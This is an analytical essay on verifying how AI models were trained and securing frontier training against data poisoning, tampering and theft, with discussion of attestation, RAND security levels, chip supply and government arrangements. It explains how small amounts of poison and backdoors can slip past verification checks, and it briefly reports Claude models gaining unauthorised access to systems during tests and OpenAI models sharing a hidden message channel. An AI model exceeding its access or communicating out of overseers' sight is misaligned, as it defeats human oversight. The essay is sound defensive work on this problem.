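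During training, the hardware supplies an attestation, a signed statement of which software and data it loaded. The developer also periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, and signs each one together with the hash of the previous checkpoint and a record of the data used between the two.

Saving the full state after every update would be the most thorough approach, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a problem. A model with a trillion parameters, for example, might need 14 bytes for each, including the running averages that guide training. One snapshot would take 14 terabytes, and 100,000 updates would take 1.4 million terabytes. A developer could instead keep a hash for every update and save a full snapshot only occasionally.

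### A demonstration with Trusted Platform Modules

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a small part of this chain. Their system, AICert, relies on the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component in most servers. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains the steps. As the server starts, it hashes its firmware and critical system files and stores the results in the TPM. Software can add to the TPM's registers but cannot erase earlier entries without restarting the machine. AICert then uses the TPM to tie the training instructions and data to the resulting weights, and issues a signed certificate.

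The demonstration covered only fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Aguirre and Millet give no figure for the slowdown, and no outside auditor had examined the system. The system used virtual TPMs, which are software imitations run by Microsoft, so the buyer has to trust Microsoft too. A TPM records software as it loads, but it does not stop someone who controls the running machine from changing its memory.

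A certificate that names the training data doesn't reveal whether the data contain poison. It therefore isn't enough to confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, although Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could do so. They later acknowledge that the project has yet to address how to detect poisoned models and datasets. There is still some military interest in the idea. In November 2023 the US Army asked for information about an AI "bill of materials", a list of what went into a model, for its Project Linchpin.

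### Checking a training transcript

A second approach needs no special hardware. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give a verifier a transcript containing the data in the order used, the training code and the checkpoints. It defines a proof-of-training-data as any method that uses this transcript to convince the verifier that the model was trained on that data.

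The most reliable test is to pick two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and check whether the result is close to the second. Exact agreement is impossible, so the verifier allows a small distance. Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can do it for only a few segments and must choose them with tests that use less.

One cheap test uses memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen. If the loss *L* measures how badly the model with weights *W* predicts a passage *d*, the degree of memorisation is

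M(*d*, *W*) = average *L* on unseen passages − *L*(*d*, *W*)

For honest transcripts, M was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model was trained on the passage, then declined. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern, and the verifier can detect its absence by testing 1% of the data.

The developer could still train honestly and then look for a different, innocent dataset that would lead to the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the consequence of such a forgery, which is that a model appears both to have trained and not to have trained on the same examples. Choi and colleagues block this by deriving the random starting weights and the order of the data from the data themselves. The seed for both is

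*s* = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

where H is a hash function, the *d*s are the training examples and *r* is a random number the developer chooses. Changing one example changes the seed and reshuffles everything, so a false dataset would come with an order that doesn't fit the checkpoints.

The main experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The researchers also checked published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The low-compute tests used 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any retraining of segments. These tests detected transcripts spliced together from two runs and checkpoints made by averaging others.

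Secretly added data was harder to catch. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the memorisation test didn't detect it, because a verifier cannot test passages it doesn't know about. The weights did move unusually far in that segment, which would have prompted a verifier to retrain the segment and find the discrepancy.

Poison can be far smaller than 5% of a segment. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues came to 420,000 tokens. Each of the 18,000 updates in the GPT-2 run used 491,520 tokens, so the poison would fit inside one update and make up less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot spot inserted backdoors or other small additions. It also requires the developer to reveal the data and weights to the verifier, who needs the hardware to repeat parts of the run. *Open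 Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that Choi and colleagues tested the method against only one attack at a time.

### Recording every update

Later work tries to verify the training between checkpoints. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer's computers write a signed record of each update, linked by hashes to the previous record. The record covers the data, the weights before and after, and the optimiser state, meaning the running averages that guide training. Hashing all the weights each time would be slow, so the system first compresses each weight matrix by projecting it onto a few fixed random directions. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves the compressed version the same must alter many weights at once. The system also repeats randomly chosen updates to check the recorded results.

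They tested this on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, some trained across several machines. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. An auditor can ask whether the developer used a given passage and, if the training is fully open, can also confirm that the developer left it out.

The system's chance of catching a small secret addition depends on the share of updates it repeats. As with sampling chips, if repetition were the only check and covered 1% of updates, a single false update would escape 99% of the time. Someone who needs only one poisoned update would therefore probably go undetected unless the system repeated a large share of the run, which would take more compute.

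Another weakness is that, in the fast version, a deliberately scrambled program on the developer's own computers signs the records. The security depends on the developer being unable to extract or alter the program. That may be enough to discourage researchers from cheating on a leaderboard, which is the use Liu and Sharma have in mind, but an intelligence service with an insider at the developer would have more time and skill to take the program apart.

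Cryptographers can avoid that assumption with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation gave the claimed result without revealing its inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines such proofs with a Merkle tree of the training examples, and the proof for each training step links the model's state before the step to its state afterward. These proofs are slow to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates, from timings of separate operations on one Nvidia A100 processor, that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 512 tokens would take 131 seconds. At that rate, proofs for a run of 260 billion tokens would take one processor about 2,100 years. They would still leave out the calculations that update the weights, which an auditor most needs to check.

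### Training inside secure processors

Confidential computing is much faster. The processor encrypts its working memory and isolates it from everything else on the machine, including software run by the machine's owner. It then uses a key built into the hardware to sign a statement of what it loaded. Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial GPU (graphics processor, the kind used for AI training) with this feature, and the newer B200 has it too.

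Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used an H100 and a secure Intel processor to produce signed statements linking a model to its training data. One obstacle was that training programs read examples in random order from a disk, where an intruder could change them after the first check. An ordinary running hash would also come out differently for each order. The researchers instead hash each record together with its position number as the program reads it, then multiply the results:

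hash of dataset = H(*d*₁, 1) × H(*d*₂, 2) × … × H(*d*ₙ, *n*)

The multiplication uses remainders after division by a large prime, so the product stays short. Reading the records in a different order doesn't change the product, but replacing or repeating a record does.

This added 5.9% to the time needed to train GPT-2, or 0.014% when the whole dataset fitted in protected memory. Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters took up to about 2% longer. Preparing the data took 60% longer when the dataset stayed on disk, because hashing was slow compared with the simple preparation work, but a developer has to do this only once per dataset. These figures exclude any slowdown from the secure mode itself, because the baseline also used it.

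Large models need many GPUs, which constantly exchange results, and the secure mode encrypts that traffic. Published measurements of the cost differ enormously.

| Study | Hardware | Model | Effect on training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* | Four GPUs, encryption simulated in software | GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times as long, or 3.03 times after tuning |
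| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight B200s in one server | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Same | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 24% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | Same | About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 11% longer |

Lee and colleagues had to simulate the encryption because Nvidia had not released software for secure training across several GPUs. In their set-up, *n* GPUs that combine their results *k* times per update need 4*k*(*n* − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption with authentication. For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, this meant 1,704 rounds per update. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown to about three times.

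The B200 figures are a better guide to current equipment because they come from real secure hardware, with the same machine running in both modes. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of confidential computing, which gives them an interest in reporting low numbers. The slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, while calculation hardly slowed. With 8-bit numbers the calculations finish sooner, so the traffic takes up a larger share of the time.

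Eight GPUs are very few compared with the about 4,096 processors that the larger Apertus model needed, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. The secure mode blocks the usual direct route between GPUs on different servers, so data must pass through the main processors at both ends. The slowdown for frontier training will therefore probably be at least 10 to 13% until newer hardware restores the direct route. Chantasantitam and colleagues also leave open how to combine statements from many machines when some may be compromised.

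Older GPUs without a secure mode could use spot checks instead. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) has a secure processor repeat 10 to 15% of the steps done on an ordinary GPU. For RoBERTa Large, a fairly small language model, this made training 11 to 30% slower, while doing all the work inside the secure processor would have taken about nine times as long. Like other spot checks, this method would often miss a single bad step.

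All these statements depend on keys inside chips from Intel and Nvidia. A hardware Trojan in one of those chips could sign a false record, so the proof is only as reliable as the chips, which need either accreditation or evidence-based assurance. A trusted foundry for models would therefore still have to guard against hardware Trojans, the problem that trusted chip foundries were meant to solve.

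### Content credentials for datasets

A buyer also needs to be able to read the records, whichever company made them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) offers a common format, originally designed to show where photographs and videos came from. Its content credentials are signed records that contain a file's hash and describe how the file was made. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these credentials to datasets and models.

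Most datasets cannot carry a credential inside the file, as a photograph can, so the credential goes into a separate file with a link to the data. A model's credential can list its training data as "ingredients". A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the original model and the new dataset. Each checkpoint's credential can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since, and the developer can attach an attestation from the hardware. The format can describe most of the chain.

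However, the guidance doesn't require the whole chain. The most basic credential identifies the type of model and shows that nobody has tampered with the file, but includes no information about the training data. The guidance is only a specification, so it reports no test results or overhead measurements. One of its examples even uses SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Most importantly, a dishonest supplier can sign a false credential, just as a chip plant can sign false production records.

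*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) tested the format as part of a larger system at Intel's research laboratories. Atlas runs each stage of development in a secure processor, writes the result as a C2PA record and puts it in a public log built as a Merkle tree. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages. Before a stage accepts a dataset, Atlas checks who signed it and whether its hash matches the expected value.

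Spoczynski and colleagues used Atlas to fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018, and a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, the overhead stayed below 8%. The prototype could not attest GPUs, and they assume that whoever runs the log is honest. They have shown that the links can be combined, but on models thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

### What a complete proof would show

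Even if every link were in place and every signature were valid, the proof would show only that this model came from these data by this procedure, not that the data were clean. If an attacker's 250 documents were on the web when the developer collected the data, they would have valid hashes, a place in the Merkle tree and a complete record of their use in training.

The proof does prevent later substitution. Someone who buys an expired domain can change a listed page, but the new page will not match the recorded hash. An insider who adds documents to an approved corpus changes its root, and one who replaces the finished weights breaks their link to the last checkpoint. Inspectors could therefore vet a corpus once and know that every model trained on that root used exactly what they approved.

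Training records also make faults traceable. If investigators find that a repair manual was poisoned, they can identify every corpus that included it and every model trained on those corpora. The checkpoint records show when each model was trained on the manual, so the developer can return to the last checkpoint before then instead of starting again. Without such records, a ministry that found a backdoor in one model would have to suspect everything the same developer had made.

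### Data created during training

The chain works best for documents that exist before training starts. A growing share of training data comes from other models, the model's own attempts at tasks, or its users, and this data is harder to record.

For synthetic text, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each sample. A useful record would also include the hash of that model's weights, the prompt, the settings and the random seed, so that an auditor could try to reproduce the sample. A developer who gets text from a rival's model over the internet cannot supply most of this, because the rival keeps the weights secret and may replace the model without changing its name. Synthetic text can also pass through several people or companies before it reaches the developer, who may not know that a model wrote it. The developers of the Tamil model Agaram found commercial models' text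 in their data only through an audit, and in a larger project a contractor might use a chatbot to write examples that the records attribute to a person.

Proving which data were used is even harder for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks, tools and scoring make up an environment. The training data are the model's own attempts, which do not exist until the run is under way. The method of Choi and colleagues fails here because it needs the data in advance to fix their order.

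Secure hardware could instead sign each attempt and score as they occur. The developer would also have to save the exact version of the environment and everything the model received from outside, such as web pages it opened, since those pages may change. With that record, repeating the updates, as Liu and Sharma did, could probably confirm that the recorded scores produced the changes in the weights, but not that the scores were right. A scoring program that gives extra points for insecure code under one condition can plant a backdoor even if every task description is harmless.

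Inspectors may find training environments easier to vet than web text. When the scoring program is ordinary code with a stated purpose, an engineer can read it and check whether it matches that purpose, much as a chip designer can check a circuit block. This advantage disappears when the scorer is a language model.

User feedback is as open to attackers as the public web. Signing it helps little, because a signed record can show which account gave a rating and when, but not whether the user was honest. Privacy also conflicts with auditing, because if a user asks the company to delete a conversation, its hash can remain in the Merkle tree but nobody can examine the text again. A trusted regime might have to exclude public feedback and pay identified people to rate answers instead.

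### When the supplier is a model

Accrediting a company means checking its owners, staff and procedures. A model that writes training data has none of these, so inspectors would instead start by confirming its identity by the hash of its weights. They would then ask for proof of how it was trained and on what data, and for the same proof for any model that wrote some of that data, until they reached human authors or a gap in the chain. They would also test the model for backdoors and require it to run on attested hardware, so that nobody could swap it or add secret instructions to its prompts.

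In some ways this supplier is easier to check than a company, because its weights stay fixed and inspectors can test a copy with millions of questions without having to notify it or get its consent. However, approval would cover only that exact version, and tests for backdoors are still unreliable.

Reading the text a model writes may not reveal whether the model is compromised. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text picks up the trait. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only if both models derive from the same base model, so they advise particular care when a developer trains a model on its own output.

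A developer can document the history of its own earlier model, but that model's shared ancestry with the new one makes hidden traits more likely to pass on. A rival's model avoids the shared ancestry, but the rival is unlikely to reveal how it trained the model. A model with a different base and a fully documented history, such as Comma, would avoid both problems but would be a weak teacher.

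## Securing the computers and staff that train frontier models

Signed training records protect a model only while the developer controls the machines and the people who run them. An intruder could change a filter before the data reach it, and an engineer could poison a dataset that inspectors have already approved. A trusted foundry for AI would therefore need a guarded data centre and vetted staff, the equivalent of IBM's cleared production line.

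### RAND's five security levels

Security is usually measured against the five levels (SL1 to SL5) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Each level is defined by the attackers it should usually stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

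| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, several approvals for sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers of defence |
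| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users. Protection must match what the US government requires for top secret intelligence. Hardware and software must come from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

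*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top security level into 43 controls, to be in place by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers must plan these years ahead. According to its *Security Architecture Overview*, developers would build, train and internally use models on a network cut off from all outside networks. Encrypted lines could connect several sites, including an office in San Francisco, so researchers would not all have to move to a remote base. Every site would have to follow the physical security rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding classified information.

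### Which measures protect integrity

RAND designed its security levels to stop theft, and it explicitly left out data poisoning and the wider problem of protecting a model's integrity. Some of its measures also work against tampering, but others depend on a thief having to move a lot of data. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and if outgoing data were capped at one gigabyte a day, copying one terabyte would take almost three years.

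A cap on outgoing data does not stop poisoned data from coming in, and the poison can be very small. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 420,000 tokens planted a backdoor. At four bytes per token, that is about 1.7 megabytes, while a developer training on 100 trillion tokens has to bring in about 400 terabytes of text.

| Measure | First required | Against theft | Against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
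| Cap on outgoing data | SL4 | Strong | None |
| Limit on queries per account | SL3 | Hinders copying a model through its answers | None |
| Several approvals for sensitive actions | SL3 | Useful | Useful if it also covers data and filters |
| Regular comparison of systems with a clean baseline | SL3 | Useful | Good for software, but weights change constantly during training |
| Hardware-protected logs | SL4 | Help investigators | Help investigators |
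| Isolated network | SL5 | Strong | Stops remote intruders, but not poison in approved data |

Banerjee and Aarne propose measures against tampering. The developer would keep datasets on storage that nobody can overwrite, hold copies in separate places and regularly check their hashes. Before a model is deployed, several people would have to approve it, and an independent person would confirm that it matches the authorised checkpoint.

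A regime meant only to protect integrity could skip some of RAND's more disruptive measures, such as the cap on outgoing data. But it would need security above SL3, because an intelligence service that can break into the network to steal weights can probably alter files there too.

### Employees, executives and AI agents

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds an insider threat programme, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and a ban on unauthorised devices. The ban is reasonable because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

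Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work on data filters so that, for example, one team detects spam and another looks for hidden messages. No single employee would then know how to get poisoned data past every filter. They acknowledge that this lowers productivity, may produce worse filters and gives great power to the few people who understand the whole system. Such knowledge is also hard to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some technical methods.

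Executives are harder to control than engineers, since they can present unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own conduct. RAND's SL4 partly addresses this by giving the security team the authority to resist pressure from the rest of the company. Outside inspectors could also help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees. The arrangement resembles the American chip programme, in which IBM oversaw security at plants that GlobalFoundries ran. But evaluators add to the number of people with access, so a trusted regime would have to vet them too.

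The law may be a weak deterrent. Banerjee and Aarne write that American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but they know of no case that has tested whether computer crime law covers an employee who sabotages a model using access the company gave them.

Requiring security clearances would probably exclude more staff at AI developers than at chip plants. In a 2025 submission to the US government arguing for easier immigration, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad (IFP 2025). Some have since become citizens and could obtain clearances, but a rule that admitted only cleared citizens would exclude many others. Pentagon officials gave a similar reason for abandoning the trusted foundry rules at leading-edge chip plants, which recruit worldwide. A developer could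 exclude fewer people by requiring clearances only for those who can change the data, filters or weights.

AI agents now have some of the same access as employees, but background checks don't work on them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Another company had misconfigured the test environment and left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic called this a failure of operational security as well as a problem with the models' behaviour. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months before discovering that they shared what amounted to a message board. Such a channel can compromise training even if no one steals the weights.

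### The levels developers have reached

Leading developers do not publish a RAND security level for their own systems, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker also says that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops. That practice would not meet SL2. In March 2025 IFP wrote that no AI training data centre had reached SL4, though it expected one could within a few years.

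Anthropic uses a different scale. When it adopted its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it aimed to stop most attackers who lack a state's resources, but not sophisticated insiders. The closest RAND equivalent is SL3 without part of its protection against employees. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required better security than Anthropic had at the time.

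### Special Compute Zones and federal sites

IFP proposed that the government create Special Compute Zones, areas where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up environmental permits, help finance power plants and use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put urgent orders first, to obtain scarce equipment such as transformers. In return, every company in a zone would have to meet the same security requirements, and faster construction would compensate them for the expense.

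IFP would start with existing government security standards, but it considers them inadequate against the best attackers. Officials would therefore also help companies screen staff, check suppliers and test their defences. IFP also wants the Department of Defense to build and run a pilot cluster at SL4. Classified data centres already exist, but IFP argues that they were not designed for the performance and scale that frontier training requires.

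The proposal does not include a cost estimate. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the smallest cluster in a zone would cost $250 billion to $300 billion, most of which private companies would pay. A pilot cluster could be far smaller.

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Existing guards and fences make a break-in harder, but they do not protect against the tenant's own staff or poisoned data.

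The closest existing precedent for a secured government cluster may be El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that cost about $600 million and does classified work on nuclear weapons. It has more than 44,000 processors suitable for AI, over ten times as many as the larger Apertus model needed. El Capitan shows that the government can run a large cluster under heavy secrecy, but it mainly simulates physics, and its operators do not have to bring in a new copy of the web for each project.

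### Where AI chips come from

TSMC made El Capitan's processors, which the American company AMD designed. It also makes Nvidia's and Google's leading AI accelerators, the processors used for training. TSMC usually then joins the finished processors to stacks of fast memory in an advanced package. Most of the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron is the American supplier.

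Chip production has begun to move to the United States. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. At that time, the chips still had to go to a foreign plant, in Taiwan, for packaging.

The ownership rule for accredited defence suppliers excludes TSMC, even for chips made in Arizona. The government could make an exception and require a proxy board, as it did for GlobalFoundries. However, the Arizona plant relies on technology and engineers from Taiwan. The board would have to either accept staff it could not fully vet or cut the plant off from Taiwan, which could leave it unable to keep up.

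A strict rule would leave two main choices. One is GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, which is comparable to the TSMC process that Nvidia used for its V100 accelerator in 2017. The V100 performs up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against about 990 trillion for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The 90-day Apertus estimate is based on 4,096 processors of the H100's generation. Replacing them would take about 32,000 chips like the V100, which would use more than three times as much electricity. Both figures would be higher in practice because the older chips also have less memory and slower connections.

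The other choice is Intel's 18A process. But TSMC manufactured Intel's own Gaudi 3 accelerator, released in 2024. Moving a design to Intel would take years and would not solve the shortage of accredited memory suppliers.

For the next few years, a strict ownership rule would therefore reduce a model's capability more than most other security measures would. It would be more practical to buy commercial accelerators and demand evidence that they are sound, as the Pentagon now does for chips that no accredited plant can make. The remaining risk is serious because the same accelerators would sign the training records. Buying from two unrelated designers and repeating some of the training on both companies' chips would offer a partial check, though TSMC might manufacture both.

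### What security costs in time

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). This is a rare public example of a leading developer delaying a model for security. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

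The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Six weeks is how much later one training run starts, while the two or three days are a forecast of how much later AI will reach a certain level of ability. Anthropic's researchers are continuing smaller experiments during the delay, and what they learn can improve the later run. Amodei expects this to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, so he appears to expect a larger effect on Anthropic's progress than the model predicts.

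A recurring delay has a larger effect than a single one because each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the project's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

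The third figure needed to evaluate a trusted foundry is the capability lag between its models and the best commercial ones. If the trusted run started six weeks after a rival's and everything else were equal, the lag would be six weeks, or less if the developer used the time to improve its methods. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

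The delay also combines time spent on security with time spent on alignment, and it excludes the daily burden of working under tight controls. If those controls made staff 10% less productive, a year's work would take almost six weeks longer. That slowdown would recur with every generation of models, while the delay from moving to a more secure data centre would mostly happen once.

### The argument for public funding

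IFP considers weak security a market failure. The public would suffer if a hostile state stole or sabotaged a powerful model, but a developer that spends enough to prevent this may fall behind rivals that don't. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading companies wrote that society may need time to develop security measures, but that competition also discourages any company from slowing down alone.

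Banerjee and Aarne explain why the problem is worse for integrity than for availability. Customers notice an outage immediately and the company loses revenue, so it pays for reliable computers. A dormant backdoor costs the company nothing until someone finds it. Engineers would also rather avoid the inconvenience that many security measures create.

The main reply is that the market already rewards caution. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in it once the recruits told them so. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the press. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares also jumped on the day it announced the delay. They were up about 8% in early trading, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026).

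One day's share price is weak evidence, especially since Amodei proposed AI laws in the same essay. Investors may have been reacting to those proposals, or to the prospect of less trouble with regulators. The recruitment argument is stronger, but it works only for practices that outsiders can see. Job candidates can check whether a company publishes safety reports, but not whether someone has tampered with its data filters.

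Liability has the same weakness. A company that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to secure those models, but to win damages, a victim must discover the backdoor and show that the developer was careless. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules but does not think they are enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that companies' incentives don't match the public's.

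Taxpayers need not pay for everything to correct a market failure. Ortutay's (2026) *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. A company with that much money can afford guards and secure buildings, and a rule that applied equally to its rivals would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of paying for them. The case for public money is stronger for things no single company has reason to provide, such as a pilot SL4 cluster whose lessons everyone can use, and inspectors who can tell customers which developers meet the standard. The chip programme offers some support for funding inspectors, because some accredited companies found that their status impressed commercial customers as well as the Pentagon.

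## Three ways to organise trusted training for AI, with costs and delays

A government that wanted trusted AI could copy any of three arrangements the Pentagon has used for chips. It could own the training facility, as the NSA owned its chip plant at Fort Meade. It could pay a commercial developer, as the Pentagon paid IBM, to run an accredited enclave, a guarded part of the company with vetted staff and data. Or it could buy from any developer that supplies good enough evidence, as the Pentagon now does for the most advanced chips.

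| | Government-owned facility | Accredited enclave | Evidence-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An agency or a contractor working only for it | A commercial developer, under government inspection | Any developer, with independent testers |
| What inspectors vet | All staff, computers and data | The staff, computers and data behind one model | The finished model and its training records |
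| Attackers it mainly stops | Company insiders and dishonest data vendors | Hackers, dishonest vendors and many insiders | Anyone who swaps the weights or plants a crude backdoor |
| Likeliest failure | It falls behind or loses its funding | The host falls behind, leaves or quarrels with the government | The tests miss a well-hidden backdoor |

Strangers can poison training data by posting text online, and ownership and guards don't prevent this. A government facility or an enclave would therefore also have to exclude text that outsiders can edit.

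Researchers and policy groups have proposed many parts of such a regime, but none of the proposals discussed here is for a full trusted foundry, with vetted staff, computers and data.

### A government-owned facility

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt University, 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government should build its own data centres, train its own models, organise public data for them and hire the necessary experts. They worry mainly about the government depending on a few companies. A sole supplier can raise its prices, and its leaders might withhold a product because they disagree with government policy. They also point to the government's long experience of guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets. Their proposal has the same ownership as a trusted foundry but lacks its checks on inputs, since they do not discuss poisoned data.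 They also do not estimate the cost.

In a hostile line-by-line reply, Lockwood, who used to work on government supercomputers, argues that AI experts willing to work for modest pay do not exist, and that the government would have to pay some of them more than the president. Lockwood adds that expensive processors would sit idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget. Lockwood also rejects the comparison with the moon landings, because nobody could make money by going to the moon, while private companies already compete fiercely to build AI.

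The argument about pay is strong. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. A federally funded research centre would partly solve this, because it belongs to the government's research system but an outside organisation runs it and can pay more. Caltech runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. Such a centre could also keep paying its staff during a budget lapse, as Lockwood's employer once did.

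Lockwood is less convincing on security, claiming that frontier training sites are at least as well protected as classified data centres. No AI training data centre had reached even RAND's Security Level 4 by March 2025, according to the Institute for Progress.

Lockwood also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product over a policy dispute. There was a partial example in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on how the military could use the company's Claude models, especially for surveillance and warfare (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A federal appeals court later backed the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Although the government dropped the supplier, the military still lost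 a leading model because of the dispute.

A government facility would avoid such disputes, but it would still have to match companies that spread their costs over millions of customers. The NSA's chip plant closed because it could not do that.

### An accredited enclave inside a commercial developer

In an enclave, the developer would set aside a cluster, and the government would clear everyone able to change the data, filters or weights. Inspectors would approve a corpus and record its hash. The developer would train the model on that corpus, and the government would check that its own copy of the model matched the approved weights. The developer could sell the same model to everyone else, much as IBM made commercial and military wafers on one production line.

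That arrangement is cheap only if the company wants to sell the vetted model. If the restricted data made the model worse, the company would train another one for its commercial customers, and the government alone would have to pay for the vetted run.

Banerjee and Aarne propose many of the controls an enclave would need, but as voluntary NIST standards without accreditation. Their three levels would correspond to RAND's SL3 to SL5. The lowest would defend against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, the next against about 100 people with $10 million, and the highest against 1,000 people working for years with close to $1 billion. A state willing to spend that much could set up a data vendor or recruit several employees, so an enclave built to the middle level would leave a serious gap.

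They would also test the defences directly. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developer's systems, and security companies would try to poison its models on a separate test cluster. These tests would give accreditation a public, or at least official, record of how often deliberate attacks succeed, which the chip programme lacked. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory in its third year for developers with large federal contracts.

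*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, recommends a "Know Your Supplier" rule under which organisations check the security of every company that provides their AI data. It also warns that access controls and encryption don't stop data poisoning.

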